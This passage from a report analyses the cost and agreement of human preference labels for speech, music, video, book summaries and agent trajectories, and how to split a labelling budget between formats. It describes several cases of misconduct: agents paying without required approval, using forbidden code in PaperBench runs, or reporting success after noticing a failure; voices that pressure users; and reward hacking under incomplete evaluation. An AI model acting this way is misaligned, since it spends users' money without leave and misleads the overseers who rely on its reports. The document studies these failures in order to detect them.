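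Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), in *GSRM*, had people rate how natural 6,579 artificial conversations sounded. The recordings averaged 49 seconds, and an average of 6.8 raters judged each one. They scored the strength of the emotion, whether it suited the context, intonation, pacing, hesitations and other non-speech sounds, mispronunciation, and how human the speech sounded overall. A second set of 490 dialogues came from a model that can listen and speak at once, so its speech could overlap with the user's.

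When the researchers randomly split each recording's raters into two groups, the groups' average scores for human-likeness correlated at 0.53. Inverting the formula above gives a reliability of about 0.25 for one rater. This is close to the 0.24 to 0.31 that Broukhim and colleagues found with a different question and different raters, so relying on one listener per recording looks unsafe.

None of the seven scores in *GSRM* measures whether a voice pressures or misleads the listener. A voice that sounds warm, well paced and fully human could score highly on all seven while pressuring someone not to cancel a subscription.

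Annotators tend to answer simpler questions in larger collections of speech preferences. In *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected judgments on 99,000 pairs of synthetic recordings of the same sentence. Sixty-nine professional annotators marked pronunciation errors and decided which recording sounded more natural. Two people judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed, for an average of 2.49 judgments per pair.

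Zhang and colleagues put the market value of this work at about $70,000, or $0.28 per judgment and $0.71 per pair. Removing ties left 79,000 pairs, and then removing pairs in which one recording was much less intelligible than the other left 44,000. That raises the cost to $1.59 per usable pair.

Two randomly chosen annotators agreed 50.7% of the time when ties were allowed as an answer and 69.0% of the time when ties were excluded. For ordinary speech, agreement was 74% in Chinese but 62% in English, which the researchers attribute to most annotators being native Mandarin speakers. A developer that hires one pool of raters for every language may therefore get noisier labels in some languages at the same price per judgment.

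Recordings of real conversation are a better source for timing and spontaneity. *SDiaReward* (2026), a collection of spoken-dialogue pairs, favours real-world recordings but leaves larger studies of listeners' finer preferences to future work. *TurnNat* (2026) tests turn-taking, the way speakers time their replies and pauses. Three native English speakers compared a natural exchange with an altered version in each of 150 pairs and chose the one with more natural turn-taking. The researchers used these judgments only to validate their test, so they add little to the supply of training labels.

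*Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* found that only 6% of roughly 500 screened audio papers used preference signals directly. This low share is consistent with the claim that expensive formats have fewer labels, but a price gap of 1.7 seems too small to explain it alone.

### Music raters often stop listening early

A song can last minutes, so a rater paid per task has a reason to decide quickly. In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), 31 annotators judged 4,027 pairs of generated tracks. For each pair, they chose the more musical track and the one that better followed the instructions, scored their confidence in each choice and explained their reasons.

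The tracks averaged 69 seconds, but annotators listened to each for an average of 23 seconds, and they played half of the tracks for 13.5 seconds or less. When several annotators judged the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time on musicality and 69% of the time on following the instructions.

Other projects let people judge music after hearing only a few seconds. *Music Arena* (2025), a public site where visitors compare generated music, lets them vote after four seconds of each track. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) cut every track to ten seconds for its 7,800 questions about which clip people preferred. Shorter listening makes each label cheaper, but the label covers only the part people heard.

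Ma and colleagues tested a music reward model on Music Arena tracks lasting one to two minutes. It predicted the human choice 64% of the time when it used only the first ten seconds of each track, and 81% of the time when it could use up to two minutes. The difference was much smaller on the researchers' own pairs, so developers would have to check how much the later part of a track matters for their own music.

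Separate questions also reveal conflicts that a single verdict would hide. In 18% of the votes that Ma and colleagues collected, the more musical track was not the one that better followed the instructions. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), workers on Mechanical Turk judged 2,520 pairs for fidelity (sound quality) and musicality, and the two verdicts matched in only 61% of pairs.

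### Video needs several verdicts

Suppose a user asks for a video of a brown dog catching a ball. One video is sharp and well lit, but the dog's legs pass through each other as it runs. In another, the dog moves convincingly but is white. If a rater only picks the better video, a developer cannot tell whether the rater chose it for its image quality, its movement or how well it matched the request.

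An overall preference may also reveal little beyond which generator made the video. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, examined GenAI-Bench, an existing set of human preferences, and could predict 74% of the labels knowing only which two generators had produced each pair of videos. A reward model could do well on such data by recognizing the style of a stronger generator, and then fail to notice when a video shows events in the wrong order.

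Many datasets therefore have raters judge different aspects of a video separately. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) provides 182,000 human annotations covering visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matches the prompt. *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (2026) divides the ratings similarly for videos of people. Its raters judge spatial quality as if the video were a series of images, and judge flicker, stutter and smoothness separately.

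Asking raters for several scores instead of one overall score doesn't necessarily multiply the labeling cost, because a rater can answer several questions after watching a video once. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) describes Video-Bench, in which four people rated each of 8,799 videos on nine dimensions, five for how well the video matched the prompt and four for its quality. This produced 36 scores per video, but may have required only four viewings of each.

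None of these quality and prompt-match scores measures harm. A realistic, smoothly animated video of a politician confessing to an invented crime could score well on all of them if the user had asked for it, and higher quality would make it more dangerous. Harm therefore needs its own label, from raters who know the developer's policy. Combining that label with the other scores would let excellent motion offset harmful content.

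### What video labels cost

Published projects rarely report size, time, pay and agreement together, so a planner has to combine several sources. *GenRM-Flow* drew its 84,597 motion preferences from 48,757 videos, so each video appears in about 3.5 pairs on average, which spreads the cost of generating it across several comparisons. The researchers also removed labels with low agreement, so they paid for more ratings than the final count shows.

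Longer videos take much more time to judge. *NarrLV* (2025), which evaluates videos that tell a story, had three people judge each pair, with two experts supervising. Annotators spent roughly three to six minutes per video. At the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid, three ratings of a two-video pair would cost $3.60 to $7.20 before supervision, about the same as nine ratings of a speech pair. All three annotators still gave different answers on some pairs.

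*PlaylistEval* (2026) covers very long videos, up to a day or more. Its annotators compared two written answers about the footage rather than two videos. The paper reports 87 hours of annotation at an average of $8.23 an hour, and results for 152 pairs of answers, each judged by three annotators. If all of the time went on those pairs, each judgment took about 11 minutes and cost $1.57, or $4.71 per pair.

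The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the researchers had designed one answer in each pair to be better, and a model retrieved the key moments so that the annotators did not have to watch everything. Retrieval makes day-long footage affordable to label, but if the model missed an important event, the annotators probably did too.

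Judging exactly when something goes wrong takes even longer. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) studied people who recorded how excited they had felt while playing a video game. Labeling a whole session continuously takes about twice as long as the session. The researchers built a system to predict when a player's excitement changed, so that players labeled only those moments. In a study with 25 people, this reduced mental and physical workload without lowering the quality of the labels, though it saved time only under some conditions. A similar method might help raters find the moment when a voice turns hostile, but that would need to be tested separately.

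*SkyReels-V2* (2025), a paper on a video generator, cites the high cost of collecting and annotating motion data as the reason for building a semi-automatic pipeline. This is direct evidence that expensive labels can lead a developer to collect fewer of them from people, although it comes from one team and one kind of label.

### What raters miss in transcripts and still frames

The cheapest way to label speech or video is to have raters read a transcript or look at a few frames instead of playing the recording. A transcript takes no longer to judge than any other text, and a rater can look over the frames in seconds. The resulting labels may be good for the words or the scenery, but they cannot cover behaviour that the transcript or frames leave out.

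| What raters get | What their labels cannot cover |
|---|---|
| A transcript | Manipulative or hostile tone, pacing, hesitation, interruptions, background sound |
| The first seconds of a recording | A later change of tone, a song that falls apart, harmful content near the end |
| A few still frames | Implausible movement, stutter, brief images between the frames, the soundtrack |
| Moments chosen by a model | Anything important that the model overlooked |

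Tone can change how a sentence affects the listener. If a voice assistant says "you can cancel at any time" in a wounded voice, it may pressure a lonely user, but the transcript contains only a correct statement about the subscription.

Raters who label a video from sampled frames can miss brief events. Eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second clip are 1.25 seconds apart, so an image that appears for half a second has a 40% chance of showing up in one of them. With eight frames from a one-minute clip, the chance is about 7%. Raters would need 120 frames from that clip to be sure of seeing the image, and playing the video may be quicker than checking that many.

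Showing annotators more frames of a video doesn't help if the order of the frames is lost. Li and colleagues cut videos into six segments and shuffled them. Both versions contained exactly the same frames, so no one could have told them apart from an unordered set, but people who watched the videos identified the original in all 45 pairs they judged. In another test, the researchers froze some frames to create a stutter, and viewers preferred the smooth original in 93% of pairs. For *GeneVA* (2025), a dataset of faults in generated videos, annotators had to play each video in full before they could mark problems with motion, physics or shapes.

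A developer that labels speech from transcripts can pay people to listen to a sample and find out how much accuracy it is losing. At the rates in the study by Broukhim and colleagues, nine listeners for each of 500 pairs would cost $2,040. A second panel on the same pairs would double the cost, but it would show how often two groups disagree even when both have heard the recordings. If the transcript labels disagree with the listeners' labels clearly more often than that, the transcripts omit something that affects the verdict.

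## What it takes to label long documents and agent trajectories

A rater can usually choose between two spoken answers just by listening to them. Long documents and agent trajectories are harder to judge because there is much more to take in and because the rater has to check the output against an outside source, such as the book behind a summary, the code base an agent edited or the website where it placed an order. This checking can take far longer than reading the output. A one-page summary of a novel takes a few minutes to read, but the novel takes about 12 hours.

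### Judging a summary of a whole book

The 12 hours is an average from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a 2021 OpenAI project. Writing a summary took labelers another hour, so the whole job took over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks used for training. OpenAI estimates that in the time it took to collect about 100,000 small labels, people could have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

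For its final evaluation, OpenAI paid for two people to read each of 40 popular new books in full, write a summary, and rate the summaries by the models and by the other reader. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on the relative quality of the models' summaries.

As with short passages, a labeler who compares several summaries after one reading spreads the cost of that reading across the comparisons. At $20 an hour, 12 hours of reading adds $240 to a single comparison but $12 to each of 20 comparisons. However, 20 labels on one book are probably less useful for training a reward model than one label on each of 20 books.

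*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) avoided paying for the reading by recruiting 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 of those books, and GPT-4 broke each summary into about 24 claims. Someone who had read the book then marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book where possible.

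Even so, checking five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200. That is $40 per summary, or $1.65 and five and a half minutes per claim. Paying for 12 hours of reading at the same rate would have raised the cost per book to about $420.

Few annotators had read the same book, so Kim and colleagues found a second reader for only two books. The two readers agreed on 91% of 115 claims. Because most claims were faithful, two people choosing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, was 0.62, which is respectable but much less impressive.

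### Errors that short excerpts hide

To make training affordable, OpenAI split each book into about 200 passages. A model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Raters compared summaries of a single passage or group, which took minutes instead of hours.

Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other model-written summaries, so a mistake in an early summary looked like a fact to later raters. Summaries of whole books scored well below summaries at any single stage. Raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

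Some errors can't be detected from a short passage alone. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance. Splitting a book can also hide a clue that matters only 200 pages later, or a resentment that builds through details too small to appear in any chapter summary.

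Kim and colleagues' results suggest that many errors in book summaries cannot be disproved with a single passage. Of 205 unfaithful claims they analysed, half required indirect reasoning about the story to refute, while the book directly contradicted only 37%. One summary claimed that a mother discovers a theft and confronts the thief, but no single excerpt can prove that the confrontation never happens.

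Checking claims one by one also misses whatever the summary leaves out. A summary of a drug trial could omit the deaths and still pass a check of every sentence. Kim and colleagues therefore asked readers for general comments on each summary, and the readers reported important omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. OpenAI's readers found a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency.

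### Comparing professional work

Workplace documents often come with source files that the rater must also understand. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, with outputs such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. Professionals from the same occupation compared pieces of work, some by models and some by people, without being told which were which.

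The average comparison took over an hour. An expert's first grading of a task took an average of 109 minutes, about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional would have needed to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues value that grading time at $86 using median wages, but note that such experienced people probably cost more. To evaluate one model on 220 tasks, three experts graded each of three attempts per task, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work.

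Allowing 109 minutes instead of 45 in the earlier worked example would raise the price of a trajectory label from $352 to about $852.

Other experts also rated how bad GPT-5's losing entries were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", but about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In 23% of ratings, the second expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. A bare preference label records the same loss in all of these cases. Once an expert has spent an hour on a comparison, asking how serious the problem is adds little to the cost.

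Research code can take far longer to grade. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch. Grading a single attempt could take an expert tens of hours.

### Going through one agent trajectory

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a two-night trip for under $600, and to get approval before paying for anything. After 150 steps, the agent reports that it has booked the trip for $560. But it paid without asking, and it mistook the hotel's nightly price of $180 for the price of the whole stay, so the trip will cost $740.

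The rater starts by reading the log, beginning with the request and then going through each action, the agent's stated reasoning and the result. If the agent uses a screen, the rater also looks at what was on it. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators received a video of each run on a phone and screenshots of every step. The log of the trip shows that the agent compared hotels, noted their prices, corrected a sum in the food budget and paid.

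The rater may not be able to tell from the log alone that $180 was the price per night, and may have to retrace the agent's actions and open the hotel's page. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts judge 1,302 web agent trajectories and let them open the websites when the screenshots weren't enough. If a live site has changed since the run, the rater can no longer check it, so a developer may need to keep a working copy of the site. For code, Starace and colleagues reran each submission on a fresh machine, which helped to distinguish real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

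Next, the rater compares the final state with the request by looking at the bookings, confirming the dates and adding up the real prices. A program can do some of this, but *CUARewardBench* (2025), which covers agents that operate a desktop computer, used human annotators even though its tasks came with checking scripts.

The rater must then consider side effects and permissions. Lù and colleagues asked whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, such as buying several irrelevant products. A rater answering that question would not flag the hotel payment, which was necessary for the booking but unauthorized. To flag it, the rater has to notice the condition in the original request and search the log for the user's approval. A developer who cares about permission should ask raters about it separately.

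The last job is to find the step that caused the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. The hotel mistake comes from a real trajectory in its collection, in which an agent recorded nightly prices as two-night totals from step 73 onwards. Later checks corrected another part of the budget but not the lodging cost.

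In half of the 1,140 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, at least 48 steps followed the root cause, and in 28%, more than 100 did. A rater who reads only the last few screens will usually miss the root cause. A single root-cause label would also record only one of the example's two faults, the misread price or the unauthorized payment.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators also marked the step where the agent first explicitly recognizes its failure. This label could help a developer tell an agent that overlooked its mistake from one that noticed it and reported success anyway.

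### Good results from bad conduct

If $180 had covered both nights, the trip would have come in under budget and the bookings would have looked perfect, but the agent would still have spent the user's money without permission. A developer that labeled only the result would reward the whole run, including the payment.

This also happens in practice. Starace and colleagues barred their agents from using the original researchers' code. A program searched the logs for forbidden web addresses, and people reviewed the matches. Agents had used a forbidden source in 10 of 646 runs, and the team changed those scores to zero. A grader who saw only the submitted code could easily have given those runs credit.

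Raters can also miss actions that leave no trace. *CUARewardBench* counts a run as a failure if the agent makes harmful changes that the user did not ask for, but annotators look for those changes in the computer's final state. They would therefore pass an agent that opened a colleague's salary file and closed it again.

An agent can also fail despite behaving well. An agent told to wait for approval will finish without a booking if the user never replies, and a label based on the result would penalize it for following instructions. *CUARewardBench* therefore includes labels for bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones.

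### How many raters a long task needs

Raters agree much more readily on whether a task succeeded than on what went wrong.

| Judgment | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a desktop task was fully completed | 89–99% | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* |
| Whether a web task succeeded | 89% | Lù and colleagues |
| Whether a phone task succeeded | 88% | *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* |
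| Which piece of professional work was better | 71% | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Which role in an agent system was at fault | 66% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Which step was at fault | 40% | Zhang and colleagues |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because two people guessing would agree about success about half the time but would almost never pick the same step out of 150. Still, in 38% of pairs, the annotators chose steps more than 20 apart, so they were not just disagreeing over neighbouring steps.

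Agreement gives a rough idea of how many raters a label needs. Suppose each rater is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree on a yes-or-no question if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 89% implies that a single rater is right about 94% of the time, which may be good enough for labeling success. Agreement of 71% implies that a rater is right only about 82% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of three experts would raise that to 92%, but would also raise the cost of a GDPval comparison from $86 to $258. The calculation assumes that every case is equally hard and has a right answer, which is doubtful for professional work that experts judge partly on style.

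Some safety questions are also harder to label consistently than others. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labeled 50 unsafe trajectories. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 85% of the time on where the risk came from and on what harm could result, but only 67% of the time on how the agent had failed. A developer can therefore expect fairly consistent labels on whether an agent did something harmful, but should pay for more opinions on how it failed if it wants to train on those labels.

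### Splitting the work into parts

Starace and colleagues divided each grading job into requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 papers in their study needed 8,316 requirements, an average of 416 each. At 15 minutes per requirement, grading one attempt at a paper would still take 104 hours, but dividing the job let several graders share the work and give partial credit to incomplete attempts.

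Writing the list of requirements for one paper took several weeks and the help of one of its original authors. Developers can reuse the list for later attempts at the same paper, so the effort is much more worthwhile for a test they run many times than for training data that needs thousands of different tasks.

Graders who follow a list can overlook anything it leaves out. A separate search of the logs, not the check against the requirements, revealed the use of forbidden code. The final score is also a weighted average, so one serious failure may barely lower it when hundreds of other requirements are met.

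Cutting a trajectory into segments is even riskier. In the trip example, a rater who received only steps 101 to 150 would see an ordinary hotel payment, because the condition about approval came at the start. Giving every rater the original request and a list of the agent's permissions would solve that problem, but it wouldn't reveal the misread price, which would look like an established fact by those steps.

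### Labeling single steps

A developer can also pay for verdicts on only some of the steps. *CUARewardBench* has 346 labels for actions that mattered a lot to the outcome, especially good ones that were not obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable. Annotators mostly left out redundant actions, which did less harm and were harder to identify reliably.

Under the benchmark's definition, a step is correct if it raises the chance of success, say from 40% to 60%, and incorrect if it lowers it, say from 40% to 20%. This works for judging an agent's skill, but it can mislabel steps the agent did not have permission to take. For example, using a password it was not supposed to touch may well improve an agent's chance of finishing the task. The step then counts as correct unless it leaves a harmful change in the final state.

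Ning and colleagues instead had annotators judge whether each action was aligned, under their broader definition, which covers unauthorized consequences. One experienced annotator first removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen. Three others then independently labeled the remaining 2,264 actions from 558 trajectories, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.84). Deciding whether an action was acceptable seems much easier than finding the origin of a failure, though the two projects used different agents and tasks.

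Labels on single steps can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. Exporting a customer list and emailing a supplier may each be fine, but attaching the list to that email is a breach, which a rater can recognize only by knowing what the file contains. Failures to act, such as never asking for approval, are also hard to label this way because they don't happen at a particular step.

Annotators need precise rules for deciding which step and category to assign an error to. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had specialists in software engineering and debugging mark errors in 148 agent logs, and they found 841, or almost six per log. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the labels as inconsistent. For related problems, annotators sometimes marked the tool's step and sometimes the model's, and they had to choose between overlapping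 categories such as "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". The paper also points out that a trivial formatting error may be worth recording without lowering the verdict on the whole run. Counting bad steps would therefore be a poor way to compare two trajectories.

Cost also affects which trajectories get labeled. *CUARewardBench* included only runs of fewer than 25 steps, partly to keep annotation affordable, while the average run in *LongRCA Bench* has 156 steps. The cutoff supports the claim that expensive labels become scarce, at least in *CUARewardBench*. The missing labels are for the longest runs, where an early error has the most time to spread.

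### Summaries and highlights for the rater

A developer can also help raters navigate a long task without shortening it. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators model-written factual summaries of each stretch of a run. The summaries did not suggest who or what was at fault, and annotators had to base their verdicts on the original log. This makes raters less likely to adopt the model's opinion, but they are still more likely to miss an event that the summary leaves out. Even with this help, finding the faulty step remained difficult, as the 40% agreement shows.

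In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested highlights for people comparing videos of a robot arm moving cans. They interviewed 12 people who had used a plain interface and found that raters overlooked less visible details, struggled to settle on criteria and lost focus. Their system highlighted key moments and unusual values for features such as speed or distance from the table's edge.

In a study in which 42 people each compared 105 pairs, the highlights made labels more consistent and helped raters notice relevant details, but raters took significantly longer. Developers should therefore use highlights mainly to get better labels, which might save money if they reduce the number of raters needed.

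Highlights can also narrow what raters look for. Lyu and colleagues chose their features from what interviewees said they cared about, mainly safety, efficiency and movement quality. A rater who follows the highlights may miss a problem that no one thought to measure. For an office agent, a tool that highlighted every payment and deletion could draw attention away from a misleading email.

### Critiques written by a model

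The 20- to 30-minute reviews by Pisupati and colleagues relied on model-written critiques. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) looked for made-up content in industrial agents' work. It gave reviewers a model's verdict and the suspected location of the error with each trajectory, and they took only 8 to 12 minutes. The two groups of reviewers agreed with the model 65% and 60% of the time, so they did not simply approve whatever it suggested.

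A critique can identify the right step and still mislead the rater about the problem. The best model that Pisupati and colleagues tested located errors correctly about 88% of the time, but it both located and explained them correctly only about 65% of the time. Roughly a quarter of its critiques therefore pointed to a real error but explained it badly. The model also based each critique only on the steps up to that point, while the human reviewers could see what happened afterwards.

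A bigger problem is the errors the model fails to flag. Pisupati and colleagues had people review a trajectory only if a model had flagged at least one error in it. This kept the work manageable, but the labels cannot show how many bad trajectories the models passed as clean. If a model does not recognize that an agent needed permission, people may never see the cases where the agent acted without it.

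A developer can estimate the share of unflagged trajectories that contain errors by having people review a random sample from scratch. If they find no errors in 100 trajectories, the true share is probably below 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Reviewing the sample would cost $6,000 at 40 minutes per trajectory and $90 an hour.

Having people read everything avoids that gap, but they may still rely too much on the model's draft. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent trajectories, with more than 63,000 steps in total, and describes purely manual annotation as prohibitively expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, then two people independently reviewed each failed run in full and made the final decisions.

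They agreed closely, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 on the main labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues' annotators, who had no suggested answer, chose the same faulty step only 40% of the time. Shorter runs and different tasks may explain some of that gap. But two people who start from the same draft can also agree because they both accept a mistake in it. A developer can check for this by giving some raters the trajectories without the draft and comparing their verdicts with those of the other raters.

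## Dividing a labeling budget between formats

At the two illustrative prices given earlier, $1 million buys about 384,000 verdicts on short text or 2,840 on agent trajectories. A developer that wants good behaviour in both formats has to decide how many text labels to give up to get more trajectory labels. That depends on how much a mistake matters in each format and how quickly extra labels reduce mistakes.

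### The best split under a simple assumption

Suppose that a format's remaining error, meaning the share of outputs that still break the developer's standard after training, is proportional to 1/n^b. Here n is the number of labels and b measures how fast labels work. If b is 0.5, four times as many labels halve the error. Each format also has a cost per label, c, and an importance, w, which reflects how often people use the format and how bad a mistake in it would be. The developer wants to make the total weighted error as small as the budget B allows:

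$$\text{minimize } \sum_i \frac{w_i}{n_i^{\,b}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i n_i = B$$

One more dollar spent on format i buys 1/c_i labels and lowers the total by b·w_i / (c_i·n_i^(1+b)). In the best split this gain is the same for every format, because otherwise the developer could do better by moving a dollar from one format to another. Solving for n gives

$$n_i \propto \left(\frac{w_i}{c_i}\right)^{1/(1+b)}$$

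The same condition means that the money spent on each format should be proportional to its remaining error multiplied by its importance.

If text and agents are equally important, b = 0.5, and an agent label costs 135 times as much as a text label, agents should get about five times as much money as text. They would still have only 1/26 as many labels and five times the remaining error. The table compares this split of $1 million with some alternatives, assuming that 1,000 labels would reduce the error to 10% in either format.

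| Split | Text labels | Agent labels | Text error | Agent error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split (84% of the money to agents) | 62,600 | 2,380 | 1.3% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| Half the money to each | 192,000 | 1,420 | 0.7% | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| Equal numbers of labels | 2,820 | 2,820 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Giving text and agents the same number of labels closes the gap mainly by making the text behaviour worse. This split is best only if an agent error matters 135 times as much as a text error. That weight could be reasonable if the text error is a clumsy sentence and the agent error is a deleted customer database. With a weight of 10, the best split would still leave the agent error 2.4 times as large as the text error.

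So a developer can care equally about both formats, divide its budget as well as possible and still leave its agents under-aligned. It would need 62,600 agent labels, costing about $22 million, to also bring the agent error down to 1.3%.

### If the curve is wrong

The power curve and the value of b are both assumptions. The table shows the best split for other values of b if the formats are equally important and prices stay the same.

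| b | Labels needed to halve the error | Share of money for agents | Text labels per agent label | Agent error relative to text error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 times as many | 73% | 51 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times as many | 84% | 26 | 5.1 times |
| 1 | Twice as many | 92% | 12 | 11.6 times |

The evidence for a power curve is mixed. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, using readers' votes as the preference labels. On tests of spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers, the models' loss fell as a power of the amount of data. On questions with a correct answer, mostly only the larger models improved this way. Tests of subjective preference showed no trend, possibly because some of them favour longer or richer answers while the reward models were becoming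 less sensitive to style. Buying more labels of a given kind wastes money if they don't improve the behaviour a developer cares about, even when each label is cheap.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found much slower growth. They had a large reward model, instead of human raters, judge up to 300,000 pairs of text answers. They trained smaller reward models on these judgments, optimized against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. The improvement grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a better fit to the data than linear or square-root growth.

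One proposed explanation is that training resembles picking the best of many random draws, and that comparisons help only by showing which draw is best. The best of 1,000 draws is usually only slightly better than the best of 100.

On this curve, the best split gives agents only about 56% of the money. Text then gets 106 times as many labels as agents but improves only 28% more. Having few labels would therefore matter far less than the power curve suggests. Aouad and colleagues tested only text, with preferences supplied by a model, so nobody knows whether agent behaviour follows the same curve.

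They also conclude that the amount a model may drift from its starting point during training should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer with few agent labels should therefore optimize less hard against them than against its text labels.

The split doesn't have to be exact. In the worked example with b = 0.5, giving agents anywhere from 59% to 96% of the money keeps the average error within 10% of its minimum. Wang, Verma and colleagues also found a wide range of good splits in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), where they divided annotation between example answers and data for the reinforcement-learning stage that follows. On most of their four text tasks, the splits that kept at least 90% of the best performance made up 55% to 75% of the possible range. Good splits for small models also tended to work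 for larger ones. If that holds across formats, a developer could try a few splits on a small model before committing its budget.

The budget model makes two assumptions that could matter more than the shape of the curve. It treats all labels in a format as interchangeable, but 2,380 agent labels spread over 50 behaviours, such as asking permission or reporting failure, average fewer than 48 each. It also assumes that text labels don't improve agents' behaviour. If good behaviour carries over from text to agents, the developer should buy more text labels than the formula gives.

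### Two rules that do worse

A labeling team with a target for the number of labels will favour the cheapest format. Suppose managers ask for 300,000 labels from the same $1 million. The team can then afford only 626 agent labels, which raises the agent error to 12.6%, almost twice its level under the best split. The average error is 6.6%, worse than for any split in the first table, even though the team delivers over four times as many labels as under the best split.

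Another common rule is to fund whatever raises a benchmark score fastest. With 1,000 labels in each format, spending another $1,000 on text cuts the text error by 1.5 percentage points, while spending it on agents cuts the agent error by 0.014 points. Text is the right choice at that stage, but that advantage shrinks as text labels accumulate. Once there are 26 text labels for every agent label, another dollar reduces error by the same amount in either format.

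A team that kept measuring both formats and weighted them properly would notice this and find the best split. But a team will put nearly all its budget into text if it fixes the split after one early pilot, or if its benchmark contains only chat questions and so doesn't measure improvement in agents.

### Why effort drifts toward what is easy to measure

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this problem in ordinary workplaces, where an employee has several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills being tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

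In the economists' model, the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention they give to all tasks, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others, even if the worker doesn't dislike them. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus should be, and in some cases a fixed wage is best. This differs from the usual advice to reward whatever an employer can measure.

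A labeling manager is in a similar position to the teachers. Text labels arrive in large numbers every week and soon have a visible effect on chat benchmark scores. A few hundred careful judgments about whether agents asked permission may have no visible effect until something goes wrong. A bonus for label counts or chat scores would lead the manager to spend more time on text, whatever the company's stated priorities.

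Holmstrom and Milgrom's suggested remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. For a developer, that could mean a separate agent-labeling team with its own budget and pay that isn't tied to label counts.

The same argument may apply to the AI model being trained. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, whose designer also wants it not to harm people in the break room. If the reward covers only the coffee, getting better at fetching it may make the robot less safe.

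Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove this in a model where an AI system divides limited effort among many qualities, and training draws effort away from those the evaluation does not cover. They argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with others. If half of all pairs of tools interact, an agent with 10 tools has about 33 qualities to check, while one with 100 tools has 2,575. An evaluation that covers three qualities per tool would cover 92% of the first agent's qualities and 12% of the second's.

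Wang and Huang's proof assumes that each quality draws separately on a fixed supply of effort. A person who spends an hour on grammar has an hour less for creative writing, but a model that learns to respect a user's wishes in chat may also respect them when it uses tools. A rater who judges a whole trajectory can also notice a bad combination of tools that nobody had listed. The result is a good reason to look for neglected behaviour, but it cannot show how bad that behaviour will be.

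### Are the expensive labels actually scarcer?

*Omni-Reward* offers one way to compare formats because it collected training data for a reward model meant to cover many modalities. The collection has about 161,000 pairs of written answers about images, 74,000 pairs of answers to text prompts, 70,000 pairs of generated images and fewer than 12,000 pairs of generated videos. It has no audio pairs, although the project's benchmark tests audio. These totals partly reflect the team's choices, since it took only 50,000 pairs from some larger datasets.

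In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 200,000 preference items covering text, images, audio and video because they found no large public dataset that covered all four. They describe preference research on video and audio as relatively scarce, but mention an image dataset with 798,000 human comparisons, so preference data is plentiful for images as well as text.

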